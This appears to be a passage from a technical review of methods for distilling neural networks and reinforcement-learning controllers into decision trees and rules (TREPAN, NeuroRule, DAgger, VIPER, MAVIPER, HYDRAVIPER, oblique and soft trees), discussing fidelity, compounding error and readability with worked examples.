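TREPAN's trees were more accurate on all four tasks than trees that C4.5 learned directly from the data, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement must come from the network's labels and the extra inputs rather than the m-of-n tests, because ID2-of-3, an older algorithm that also uses them but has no network to query, reached only 74.6% accuracy on heart disease.

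This weakens Al Iqbal's objection that one might as well train the tree on the original data. *Decision tree extraction from trained neural networks* (Dancey, McLean and Bandar, 2004) reports a similar result with a different black-box algorithm, which was more accurate than C4.5 on most of the datasets tested.

The promoter result is a good reason to look at fidelity separately from accuracy. The tree was only 3 percentage points less accurate than the network, yet the two gave different answers for 14.3% of the examples. Since there are only two possible answers, either the tree or the network was right each time they disagreed, and the accuracies imply that it was the tree in about two-fifths of these cases. Every disagreement, including those where the tree was right, would mislead someone who used the tree to learn about the network.

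Some of these trees are also more complicated than their number of tests suggests. One tree that Craven prints for the protein-coding task has two tests, but the second asks whether at least 14 of 28 conditions hold. Expressing that test as ordinary "and" rules would take about 40 million rules. A variant called single-test TREPAN avoids this problem by using one condition per test, but in most of Craven's domains its trees had lower fidelity for the same number of tests.

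Karim and Zhou (2015), in *X-TREPAN*, extended TREPAN to networks that predict numbers, which matters for controllers that output a speed or a steering angle. But the reported test results are for predicting categories. On a body-fat task with four categories, X-TREPAN got 61 of 63 cases right and single-test TREPAN got 58, a difference too small to support much of a conclusion about the method.

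### A lift controller

Craven also applied TREPAN to a network that Crites and Barto had trained by reinforcement learning to run four lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. The network performed better than the best hand-designed methods. It has 47 inputs, including which call buttons people have pressed, how long ago they pressed them, and where the other lifts are. It estimates Q, the expected return, for stopping at the next floor and for continuing past it.

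Craven ran the network for 30 simulated hours of downward traffic and recorded 16,623 states and the action the network chose in each. From these and from invented inputs, TREPAN grew a tree with four tests, containing 14 conditions in total. The tree matched the network's action in 89.4% of states in a new run with the same traffic, in 90.8% when people were also travelling up, and in 91.9% when there was twice as much upward traffic. It's encouraging that fidelity did not fall under traffic that was not in the original log, but the figures are hard to judge without knowing how often the network chose the more common of its two actions.

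Craven then plotted the Q-values of "stop" and "continue" for a sample of states. Where the tree and the network disagreed, the two values were usually almost equal. The tree nearly always chose the network's preferred action when the network rated it clearly higher. So most of the disagreements, which made up roughly 10% of cases, probably made little difference. Craven suggests adding a third category, "either", for these near-ties. This would describe the network more accurately than always choosing one of the two actions.

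Craven measured only agreement and did not report how long passengers would wait if the tree ran the lifts.

### Sensor combinations that never occur

TREPAN's main weakness is that it draws each input feature separately. For example, a drone might measure its height with both a barometer and a laser pointed at the ground. Over flat ground, the two readings always roughly agree. If the drone spent half of the recorded flight at 1 metre and half at 10 metres, a program that draws the two readings independently will produce inputs in which, half the time, one sensor reads about 1 metre and the other about 10.

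The network still returns an action for these inputs, but its training didn't prepare it for them, so the action may be close to arbitrary. The tree learner can't distinguish these examples from realistic ones, so it will use some of its tests to reproduce the network's behaviour in situations that never arise. With a limit of 15 tests, that leaves fewer for the situations that do.

TREPAN partly remedies this by checking, at each node, whether the real examples that got there have a noticeably different distribution from those higher up. If they do, it draws new examples from the local distribution. In the drone example, once the tree has split on "barometer above 5 metres", all real examples on that side have laser readings near 10, so the contradictory inputs disappear. But TREPAN has to choose the first split before this can help, and the local distributions are unreliable where there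 are few real examples. In Craven's six classification tasks, trees grown with and without local distributions had nearly the same fidelity.

Craven also ran TREPAN without queries, using only the relabelled training data. Fidelity fell on three of the tasks and changed little on two, one of which already had 20,000 examples. On the sixth, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, it rose from 89.3% to over 95%. Craven's explanation is that many features of the telephone data depend on one another, so the invented inputs were misleading. Drawing every feature uniformly over its range made the telephone trees much worse still.

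Robot sensor data is probably more like the telephone data than the data from the other tasks. Two adjacent proximity sensors detect the same wall, and a pole's angle and angular velocity are linked by physics. So adding queries may not improve a tree for a controller. Growing one tree with them and one without, then comparing the two on real readings, would show whether the queries help.

Sometimes, though, an engineer wants strange inputs. If the drone's laser breaks and sticks at 1 metre, the "impossible" combination can occur, and it would be useful to know what the network does then. Den Boef's log likewise contained no case of a robot with walls on every side, and a query can supply one. Craven considers uniform sampling reasonable for a description meant to be equally faithful everywhere. Problems arise when one small tree is built for both goals and its fidelity is reported as a single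 figure.

### Choosing better queries

The simplest way to get realistic combinations is to use whole sets of readings that occurred together. Craven points out that a robot's sensor measurements are easy to save in large numbers, and that nobody has to record the reward or the right action, because the network supplies the labels. Any robot of the same type can provide the measurements, even one under manual control. A good simulator can also generate states, and later methods generate them by running the controller.

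Another option is to stay near real data by taking a recorded set of readings and changing each one slightly. With changes of up to 20 centimetres, the drone's two height readings would still roughly agree. This is also a good way to find where the network switches from one action to another, which is where the tree needs to put its thresholds. The size of the changes is hard to choose, because tiny changes produce near-copies that add little, while large ones bring back the impossible combinations.

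Krishnan, Sivakumar and Bhattacharya (1999), in *Extracting decision trees from trained neural networks*, searched for useful inputs instead of drawing them at random. They queried the network using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates so far, to produce prototypes (typical examples of each answer). They then selected some of the prototypes and fitted a tree to them with a standard tree learner such as ID3 or C5.0. The method can produce several different trees for the same network.

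A small set of clear examples should produce a small tree. But if the search favours inputs for which the network's output is clear-cut, it will find few near the border between two actions, and the tree learner will have too little data to place the border accurately. Suppose a robot's network brakes when an obstacle is closer than 50 centimetres. Prototypes at 10 and 90 centimetres fit a threshold of 50, but they fit 30 or 70 equally well. Unless the search is kept close to real data, a genetic algorithm may also find inputs that produce a very strong response from the network but are unlike anything the robot would sense.

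### NeuroRule: recovering rules without the training data

Sometimes only the network is available, with no log or training set. Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, tested whether one can still extract useful rules in this case. Their method evolves whole rule sets. It starts with 100 of them and, over 200 generations, combines and mutates those that most often match the network's answers. A condition can compare a feature with a threshold or with another feature. When several rules apply, each adds its weight to the answer it supports, and the answer with the largest total wins. If no rule applies, a default rule gives the answer.

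The researchers used three medical datasets on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. They trained each network on patients whose measurements were in the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the distribution, then tested it on other such patients and on the extreme cases they had left out. In the main experiment, NeuroRule matched its rules to the network's outputs for real patients. In another, it used only random inputs, drawing each feature from between its lowest and highest values in the original data.

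The table below gives accuracy for patients in the middle 95%, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Network | Rules from real inputs | Rules from random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 92.5% | 89.9% | 82.4% |
| Heart disease | 90.2% | 88.6% | 84.9% |
| Diabetes | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.1% |

Random inputs did 0.7 to 7.5 percentage points worse than the training data across all three ways of dividing the patients. So the training data is helpful but not essential, at least for these tasks. The experiment still used some data, since the feature ranges came from the original patients, but for a robot one could usually get the ranges from the sensors' specifications. The researchers drew only as many random inputs as there were patients. Queries take very little compute, so it would have been interesting to see whether ten or a hundred times as many would have done as well as the training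 data.

Kodavanti and colleagues think the loss occurs because the network has inaccurate decision boundaries in regions where it had little training data, and the rules reproduce those boundaries at the expense of accuracy on real patients. This is plausible, particularly for the breast cancer data, because its features include the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei. Drawing these features independently will often produce a nucleus with a large radius and a tiny perimeter. But it's also possible that the rules matched the network badly on both random and real inputs.

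Fidelity figures for both kinds of input would distinguish these explanations, but the published tables compare the rules' answers with the patients' true diagnoses, not with the network's answers. The omission is strange because the method selects rules by their agreement with the network.

The accuracy figures still set an upper limit on fidelity. For the extreme heart patients outside the middle 95%, the network was right 71.9% of the time, and the rules evolved on real inputs were right 85.7% of the time. They must have given different answers for at least 13.8% of these patients, so fidelity was at most 86.2%. Kodavanti and colleagues present such results as evidence that the rules capture general principles and extrapolate better than the network. They may be right, which would be a good reason to use the rules for diagnosis. But a doctor who read the rules to learn how the network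 handles these patients would be wrong about its answer for at least one in eight.

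## Correcting for the states the rules lead to

When a tree controls a robot, one wrong action can lead to a state that the teacher network's log doesn't cover. The tree's next action is little better than a guess, and may take the robot further off course. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of a learner that slightly misjudges a turn around an obstacle and ends up in a dead end that its training data never covered.

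This problem is known as compounding error. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, observed it in two video games. In Super Mario Bros., they trained a simple controller to copy a planning program that could simulate the results of its moves. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its log had no examples of Mario standing right next to one. The copy often got Mario into that position, where he stayed stuck. More recordings of the planner didn't help, because they had no such examples either.

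### Why small errors can be expensive

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the copy disagrees with its teacher in a share ε of the states the teacher visits. Until the first disagreement, the copy does exactly what the teacher would do, so the probability of any disagreement during a run is at most Tε. A run with a disagreement can cost at most T more than the teacher's run, so the expected extra cost is at most T × Tε = T²ε.

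For example, consider a pole-balancing task of 200 steps, where each step after the pole falls counts as lost. If the tree matches the network in 99.9% of the states the network visits, the bound is 200² × 0.001 = 40 lost steps. At 99%, the bound is 400, which guarantees nothing because the task has only 200 steps.

This worst case can happen. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each symbol in a sequence from the previous one. Suppose it makes a mistake 1% of the time during training, when the previous symbol is always correct. When it uses its own previous prediction, one wrong symbol usually leads to another. Over 100 symbols, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes instead of 1.

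Most controllers are less fragile, because small errors are often easy to correct. Ross and colleagues describe this with a number u, the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the copy has an error rate of ε in the states it reaches, its extra loss over T steps is at most uTε. With T = 200, a 1% error rate and u = 3, that is 6 lost steps. If one wrong push can make the pole's fall unavoidable, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

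The uTε bound uses the copy's error rate in the states the copy itself reaches. A test on the teacher's log, such as the cross-validation of the rules for the five-sensor robot, doesn't measure that rate.

### DAgger: asking the teacher about the copy's mistakes

Ross and colleagues' solution is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. With a tree as the copy and a network as the teacher, it works like this:

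1. Run the teacher network on the task, and record each state and the action it chooses.
2. Fit a tree to these examples.
3. Let the tree control the robot, and record the states it reaches.
4. Query the teacher network for the action it would take in each of those states.
5. Add the new examples to all the old ones, and fit a new tree to the whole collection.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the tree that does best in a final test.

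Suppose the network always keeps the pole within 3 degrees of vertical. The first tree has no examples of larger angles, so it may choose a bad push when the pole reaches 8 degrees. In the next round, the network labels those states with the push it would use to recover, and the new tree can learn from these examples. If the new tree reaches other states that it handles badly, the following round adds examples of those.

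Arentz added turbulence while a pilot flew, which had a similar purpose, but it takes luck for random turbulence to create the problems that the copy runs into. DAgger collects examples of those problems from the copy's own runs.

Step 4 is awkward for a human teacher, who has to judge how they would steer while something else is steering, but easy for a network. DAgger is still black-box extraction, but it also needs somewhere to run the tree, usually a simulator, because the early trees might damage a real robot.

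DAgger can let the teacher choose some of the actions to keep the early runs from going too badly. At each step, a weighted coin flip selects either the teacher's action or the copy's. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* points out, DAgger doesn't average the two. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, where the copy makes all the decisions from the second round on, often works best.

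One test of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering, and the copy used a linear formula to compute its steering from a small version of the screen image. A copy trained only on the person's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, the copy almost never fell off after 5 rounds of one lap each, and never did after 15. With an older method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes the copies from different rounds at random, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

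DAgger also guarantees that, after enough rounds, at least one of the copies has an error rate close to ε_N in the states it reaches. Here, ε_N is the lowest average error that any model of the same type could achieve on the states from all the rounds. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to T. However, ε_N may be large if a tree with seven tests can't represent what the network does in those states, and more rounds won't fix this.

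DAgger is still used in its original form. For example, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to train a decision tree to imitate a controller, as the first step in explaining the controller's behaviour.

### VIPER: weighting states by what a mistake costs

Like TREPAN, DAgger has the weakness of treating all disagreements between the tree and the controller as equally bad. A tree of limited size should not use its tests to settle near-ties between actions, which caused most of the disagreements with Craven's lift controller.

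Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, fixed this with an algorithm called VIPER. They wanted small trees mainly because it is easier to prove things about them. VIPER collects data in the same way as DAgger but gives each state s the weight

V*(s) − min_a Q*(s, a)

where V*(s) is the expected return if the teacher acts from s onwards, and min_a Q*(s, a) is the Q-value of the worst action in s. The weight is therefore the most that a single mistake in s can cost.

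A state whose two actions are worth 10 and 9.9 gets a weight of 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, while a state whose two actions are worth 10 and 0 gets a weight of 10. In each round, VIPER draws a new training set from all the examples so far, with probabilities proportional to the weights, so the second state is 100 times as likely as the first to be picked each time an example is drawn. VIPER then fits a tree to the new set with CART. After the last round, it keeps the best tree from all the rounds.

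Suppose the collection has 1,000 near-ties and 10 critical states of this kind. Each group has a total weight of 100, so each makes up about half of the new training set. This is the right balance, because getting all 1,000 near-ties wrong would do as much harm as getting all 10 critical states wrong. Without the weights, the critical states would be 1% of the data, and CART would probably make no split for them if the tree could have only a few leaves.

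### A copy that is wrong almost everywhere

Bastani and colleagues give an example in which the number of disagreements is a very poor guide to the return. In a version with concrete numbers, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with positions from −9 to 9. An exit at position −8 leads down to a prize of 30 points. Position 9, at the right-hand end, has a prize of 29.5 points, and position −9 has nothing. The teacher walks left to −8 and takes the exit.

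| | Positions visited | Agrees with the teacher in | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 0 to −9 | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| Always go right | 0 to 9 | 1 of 10 | 29.5 |

The copy that always goes left makes only one mistake, walking past the exit, but it loses everything. The copy that always goes right loses only half a point, even though it disagrees with the teacher at every position except the last. The teacher would turn around at all the others and head for the bigger prize.

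Bastani and colleagues use an exact identity to compare such copies properly. The return a copy loses equals the expected sum, over the states it visits, of V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where a is the action the copy takes. Going right from position 0 loses nothing by this measure, because the teacher could still turn around and collect all 30 points. Only the last step, from 8 to 9, loses 0.5.

But VIPER's weights don't distinguish between the two copies in this example, because the weight depends on the worst action in each state, not on the action the copy takes. In the paper's version of the corridor, trying to go down where there is no exit ends the run with no reward, so every position from −8 to 8 has a weight of 30. The copy that always goes left still looks better because it makes fewer mistakes. VIPER would pick the right one only at the end, when it compares the trees' returns.

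The same problem can arise in any task with more than two actions. If "left" has a value of 10, "slightly left" 9.9 and "right" 0, the weight is 10, although choosing "slightly left" instead of "left" reduces the value by only 0.1. With two actions, the weight equals the loss from choosing the worse one.

The example also shows a problem with using the tree to understand the network. A method that optimises return should choose the copy that always goes right, even though it describes a teacher that goes left very badly. VIPER's trees imitate the network most carefully in states where a mistake would greatly reduce return, so they are more trustworthy there than in states where the best actions have nearly equal value.

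### What the theory covers

Bastani and colleagues prove their theorem for a more general algorithm, Q-DAGGER, which is DAgger with each disagreement multiplied by the state's weight. After enough rounds, one of its copies loses at most about Tε_N compared with the teacher, where ε_N is now the lowest average weighted error. DAgger's bound has the extra factor u because it treats every disagreement as if it were as harmful as the worst one. Since Q-DAGGER weights each disagreement by its own state, the guarantee is much better for a copy that is accurate in the critical states.

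The theorem covers only convex losses, which roughly means that the error, as a function of the model's parameters, has a single valley and no separate dips where the learner can get stuck. A tree's error is not convex, because its answers jump when a threshold moves or a test changes. Bastani and colleagues therefore describe fitting trees with CART as a heuristic based on the same idea. The theorem guarantees nothing about VIPER's trees, so one has to run them to find out how good they are.

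In small tasks, one can calculate the loss exactly. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) extracted rules from a network for a task with two rooms, a key and a door, which has only 16,944 reachable states. The program queried the network in every one, so it didn't need DAgger's rounds. The general worst-case bound on the lost return was too loose to be useful. A bound that adds up the return lost through each disagreement was tighter by a median factor of about 13,700, and was informative in all 15 runs. A robot with continuous sensors has too many states for this method, but the size of the improvement shows that a disagreement rate alone is a poor guide to return.

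VIPER also needs Q-values, but many networks output only a probability for each action. For these networks, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability in place of Q. If V* is the value of the most likely action, the weight becomes the logarithm of the ratio of the highest probability to the lowest. For two actions with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the weight is ln 99 = 4.6. For 0.55 and 0.45, it is 0.2.

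This treats the network's confidence as a measure of how much the choice of action matters. In theory, the two are linked if training rewards the network for keeping its choices random where the choice matters little. Otherwise, the network can be confident even when another action would do just as well. For example, it may have learned to pass a pillar on the left 99% of the time even though the right is just as good, and VIPER would then give that state too high a weight.

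### How large the trees had to be

The best-known VIPER result is for Atari Pong. The teacher, a deep Q-network that played from screen images, had a perfect score of 21. The tree instead received numbers such as the position and velocity of the ball and the paddle. Bastani and colleagues ran VIPER for 80 rounds of 10 games each. The table shows the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
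|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER's trees were 4 to 27 times smaller. But the tree that played perfectly still has 769 nodes, 385 of them leaves, so a person would have to read 385 rules to understand it. The tree that scored 20, one point short of perfect, has only 64 leaves. In a version of pole balancing, a tree with a single test got a perfect score.

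Tasks with many joints needed much larger trees. For the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the tree had 9,757 nodes and achieved a return of 4,014, which is 96% of the network's 4,189. With nearly 4,900 leaves, though, the tree may be no easier to read than the network.

Newer networks are harder to match. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) fitted trees with up to 1,024 leaves to ten networks. For seven of them, the tree's average return was close to the network's or better, but on the half-cheetah task the tree averaged 5,023 and the network 8,898. That tree still had a higher return than the 2018 network, so the gap seems to come mostly from the newer network being much better, though the two versions of the task may not be quite the same.

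VIPER's trees can also score below the network they imitate. *DiPRL* (2026), which proposes a different way to train readable controllers, compares its method with VIPER. In its tests, the VIPER trees matched the network at pole balancing but scored 164 points to the network's 283 at landing a simulated spacecraft. In a small maze with a key and a door, they scored 0.55 to the network's 0.97.

The Q-value weights don't always help. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that plain DAgger did best on simulated robots and Q-DAGGER did best on Atari games.

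### When the tree can't follow the teacher

One reason for these gaps is that a small tree may be unable to follow the path its teacher takes. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) shows this with Frozenlake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid of slippery ice without falling into holes. The teacher was an exact optimal solution instead of a network, so a bad teacher can't be the explanation. Each tree could have at most seven tests.

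On a 12 by 12 grid, VIPER's trees scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is optimal. A search that directly maximised the return found trees of the same size that scored 0.68. Vos and Verwer plotted the paths from 10,000 runs to see what went wrong. The teacher often crosses the right-hand side of the grid, and VIPER had used some of the tree's leaves to copy the teacher's actions there. But the tree never reached that side. It kept falling into holes on the left, where it had too few leaves to avoid them.

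DAgger's rounds are meant to prevent this by adding the states the tree reaches, but they also keep the old examples. The first round comes entirely from the teacher, and later rounds may include states from earlier trees that behaved quite differently from the final one. This does little harm to a large tree, which has enough leaves for everything, but in a tree with only seven tests, each leaf used for states the tree never reaches is a serious loss.

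Another approach, MoËT, trains a mixture of trees, each responsible for a different part of the state space. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one version of MoËT beat VIPER on both fidelity and return. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found the difference too small to justify the more complicated controller.

### Several controllers at once

Milani and colleagues studied teams of controllers, where the problem of unfamiliar states gets worse. If each robot has its own tree, its sensor readings depend on its teammates' mistakes as well as its own.

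IVIPER, the simplest extension of VIPER to multiple agents, trains one tree at a time while networks control all the other agents. Each tree therefore learns to work with expert teammates and may do badly when its teammates are other trees.

MAVIPER trains the trees together and makes three changes:

- All the trees act at once when it collects data, so each tree's examples include the results of its teammates' mistakes.
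- The weight of a state for one agent is an average over the actions that the other agents might take, where IVIPER assumes that they all act like the networks.
- The trees grow together, one level at a time. Before each new test, MAVIPER predicts what the finished trees would do in each example, and drops the examples in which too few of them would act correctly. There is little point in one agent doing its part of a joint manoeuvre if the others won't do theirs.

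One of the test games has two defenders, two targets and an attacker. The attacker's goal is to reach one particular target, but it isn't told which one, and the defenders succeed if they cover both. With trees at most four tests deep, the MAVIPER defenders succeeded about 77% of the time on average against a range of attackers. The figure was 33% for IVIPER and 24% for trees fitted to the networks' own runs without correction.

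The trees help to explain the difference. Each MAVIPER defender mostly used the position of a different target, so the two split up. Both IVIPER defenders mostly used the position of the attacker's real target, which left the other target uncovered and made it easier for the attacker to work out where to go. The new weights and the predictions about teammates both contributed, since the results got worse when Milani and colleagues removed either one.

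MAVIPER is slow because it has to make predictions about every teammate while growing each tree. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a faster algorithm, HYDRAVIPER, which weights each state by how much the whole team would lose from the worst combination of actions. The team can then share one set of examples, and the trees no longer have to grow together.

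HYDRAVIPER also uses simulations more efficiently. After each round it discards the states in which the choice of action makes little difference, and runs only enough new simulations to replace them. This leaves more simulations for later rounds, when the trees behave more like the final ones. At the end, it chooses the best trees by testing each candidate a few times and then using most of the remaining runs to test those that look promising. VIPER-style methods usually test all candidates equally often, which wastes runs on trees that are clearly bad.

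Chen and colleagues tested this on simulated traffic lights, where shorter queues are better. They used three junctions in Cologne and seven in Ingolstadt, and again limited the trees to a depth of four tests.

| | Network | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cologne, queue length | 18.9 | 22.1 | 25.9 | 16.7 |
| Cologne, hours of training | | 9.4 | 10.4 | 3.8 |
| Ingolstadt, queue length | 23.0 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 19.8 |
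| Ingolstadt, hours of training | | 21.0 | 14.5 | 3.1 |

In Ingolstadt, HYDRAVIPER's trees were clearly better than the network they had learned from, but in Cologne the difference was within the margin of error. Training for Cologne with a tenth of the simulation runs took about half an hour and produced trees about as good as the network. But in a navigation game where three agents have to cover three targets, HYDRAVIPER only matched MAVIPER, and both were clearly worse than the network.

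### Checking each cut by running the tree

Ringer and Tokic use the closed loop differently, to shrink a finished tree. Their program runs the tree, counts how often it uses each node, and removes a batch of the least-used ones. It then runs the smaller tree and keeps the change only if the return hasn't fallen too far. Otherwise, it splits the batch in half and tries again, until it finds the nodes whose removal caused the drop.

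The check is necessary because some rarely used nodes are crucial. An emergency manoeuvre might occur in only one run in a hundred but save the robot each time. Ordinary pruning can't distinguish the branch for that manoeuvre from one that fits noise in the sample.

On one version of the spacecraft landing task, the original tree with 1,024 leaves had an average return of 237. A tree with 126 leaves got 164, and one with 32 got 206. The increase from 164 to 206 is more likely due to noise than to removing leaves, since returns varied by about 90 to 150 points from run to run. This noise is also a problem for the method, because a program that uses such scores to accept or reject each cut will sometimes be wrong.

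### When the teacher's own states are enough

Some recent methods skip the correction. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, run a network for 1,000 episodes and fit a tree to the states it visits. They argue that this keeps the tree faithful to what the network does.

That is a reasonable choice if the tree is only meant to describe the network. The log contains the states where the network operates, while DAgger adds states that only a bad early tree would reach. A small tree fitted to DAgger's collection may use some of its leaves to describe how the network would recover from mistakes the network never makes. But Qian and colleagues also let their trees play the games and compare their scores with the networks'. When the trees play, they reach states through their own errors, and the log leaves those states out.

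Even when it is used only to describe the network, a tree fitted to the log can reveal very little. One of the networks that Qian and colleagues trained to play Ms. Pac-Man took the same action throughout its recorded games, so a tree with a single leaf matches that log perfectly. DAgger would not add anything, because a tree that always takes the same action as the network reaches the same states. Finding out whether the network ever takes a different action would require querying it in states that neither it nor the tree reaches.

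## The form of the rules and continuous outputs

M5 needed 17 formulas for the five-sensor robot's single equation because M5's tests and leaves were a poor fit for the network. The choice of tests and leaves matters even more when the network outputs a continuous value, such as a force or an angle, instead of one of a few actions.

### A diagonal boundary

Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. It chooses "right" if y is greater than x and "left" otherwise, so the border between the two actions is the diagonal of the square of possible inputs. Pole balancing has a similar border. A pole that leans right needs a push to the right unless it is already swinging back fast enough, so the correct action depends on the angle plus a multiple of the angular velocity.

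An axis-aligned tree can approximate the diagonal by cutting the square into k columns of equal width, with one threshold on y in each. The best threshold is the height at which the diagonal crosses the middle of the column. The tree and the network then disagree in two small triangles per column, one on each side of the middle. Each triangle is 1/(2k) wide and 1/(2k) high, so its area is 1/(8k²), and the two together cover 1/(4k²). Over all k columns, the area of disagreement is k × 1/(4k²) = 1/(4k).

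For 1% disagreement, k has to be 25. The tree then needs 24 tests to separate the columns and 25 more for the thresholds on y, which gives it 50 leaves. For 0.1% disagreement, it needs 500 leaves. More inputs require even more leaves. With three inputs and a border at z = (x + y)/2, the same construction needs a 17 by 17 grid of columns for 1% disagreement, which gives the tree 578 leaves.

The 50 rules are also misleading. Each one is simple, but a reader has to notice that the thresholds on y rise with x to see that the network only compares x and y.

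### Tests on weighted sums

An oblique split compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. In this example, a tree with the single test "y − x > 0" and two leaves reproduces the network exactly. TREPAN's m-of-n tests are a cruder version of the same idea.

The best oblique split is much harder to find than the best axis-aligned one. With 1,000 examples and 10 inputs, an axis-aligned learner has at most 9,990 different splits to consider, so it can try them all. A flat boundary at any angle can divide the same examples in more than 10²³ ways. Programs that fit oblique trees therefore start from random or approximate splits and improve them step by step, with no guarantee of finding the best one.

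They are also harder to read, as Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) point out in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*. A sum of two related quantities, such as an angle and an angular velocity, often has a physical meaning, but a sum of eight quantities in different units usually doesn't. A reader also needs to know how much an input varies to tell from its weight whether it matters.

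### Formulas in the leaves

Another way to get slanted borders is to keep the axis-aligned tests and put formulas in the leaves. Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018) did this for networks that estimate Q-values in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*. They grew one tree per action, with a linear formula for Q in each leaf, and the controller picked the action with the highest Q. For example, if the tree for "right" is a single leaf with Q = 50 + 10y and the tree for "left" is a single leaf with Q = 50 + 10x, the choice switches along the slanted line y = x.

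Their program fits these trees while the network plays. It collects a batch of states and the network's Q-values for them, then adjusts the weights in each leaf's formula by gradient descent, in small steps that reduce the error. If a leaf's error stops falling but is still too high, the program splits the leaf so that the Q-values on each side vary as little as possible. The new leaves start with their parent's weights, so neighbouring leaves tend to have similar formulas, which makes the tree easier to follow.

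Liu and colleagues tested this on pole balancing, on a car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and on the game Flappy Bird. Ordinary CART trees had far more leaves than the trees with linear leaves but matched the Q-values no better. M5 matched the Q-values more closely than the new method did on the car and Flappy Bird, but the new method's trees came closest to the network's return when used to choose actions. For Flappy Bird, the inputs were 6,400 pixels, so a single leaf's formula can have 6,400 weights, which is too many to read. The researchers instead highlighted the parts of the image that had the most influence.

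For networks that choose between categories, a leaf can hold a logistic formula, which turns a weighted sum into a probability for each category. Dancey, Bandar and McLean (2007), in *Logistic Model Tree Extraction From Artificial Neural Networks*, extracted such trees from networks trained on 12 classification datasets, none of which involved control. Their method builds each node's formula by refining its parent's, using only the examples that reach that node. The trees were more accurate than those from C4.5 and from the group's earlier extraction method on all 12 datasets, and they were smaller.

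On the diabetes dataset, C4.5's tree had 25 nodes and the extracted tree had seven. C4.5's tree used 23 of its nodes to classify patients with high blood glucose, while the extracted tree used one formula that adds up six measurements. The researchers thought the formula was at least as easy to understand as the 23 nodes, but they conceded that it is unclear whether the extracted trees are easier to understand overall. That probably depends on the question, because the formula quickly shows that a higher body mass counts towards a diagnosis of diabetes, while the nodes make it easier to trace one patient's diagnosis.

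### Soft trees

In a soft tree, each test uses a weighted sum of the inputs to compute the probabilities of going left and right. An input goes down every branch at once, and the output is the average of all the leaves' values, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. For example, if a tree has one test and two leaves with forces of −3 and 3, and the probability of reaching the second leaf is 0.6, the output is 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 3 = 0.6.

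A soft tree's output changes smoothly with its weights, so a program can fit all the tests together by gradient descent instead of choosing them one at a time. The output also changes smoothly with the inputs, which is an advantage for a controller. According to Deproost and colleagues, Coppens and colleagues used a soft tree to copy a controller for a tile-based game, and each leaf held the probabilities of the possible actions.

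The drawback is that a soft tree has no single path to read. In a soft tree seven tests deep, every action depends on 127 weighted sums and 128 leaves. A reader could follow just the most probable path, but a controller that used only that path would be a different one, and it may behave differently wherever the probabilities are close to even.

### Curved tests found by evolution

In *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020) allow tests with curved boundaries. Each test is a weighted sum of terms such as x₀/x₂², with whole-number exponents from −3 to 3, and can include an absolute value. An outer evolutionary algorithm looks for the formula with the fewest factors, and for each candidate formula, an inner search looks for the weights that best separate the network's actions.

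For pole balancing, one test was enough. After rescaling every input so that the recorded values run from 1 to 2, the tree pushes left if

2.39 ≤ p/a² + 3.50/w² ≤ 5.06

and right otherwise, where p is the cart's position, a is the pole's angle and w is its angular velocity. This matched the network's action in 91.45% of test states and kept the pole up in every run.

When the cart is in the middle and the pole is upright and still, the rescaled values are about p = 1.40, a = 1.33 and w = 1.47. The expression equals 0.79 + 1.62 = 2.41, which is just high enough for the controller to push left. If the pole is turning right at 0.1 radians per second, w rises to 1.59 and the expression falls to 2.17, so the controller pushes right.

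The upper limit of 5.06 is easy to overlook. Dhebar and colleagues write that the controller always pushes left when a and w are both close to 1, which means the pole is falling left. But at a = w = 1, the expression is p + 3.50, so the tree pushes right if p is above 1.56. It also pushes right when the cart is in the middle and an upright pole turns left at 0.5 radians per second, slightly faster than in any recorded state. The controller passes every test because it keeps the pole out of such states. Still, the rule is less transparent than its one-line length suggests, since its own designers misread it.

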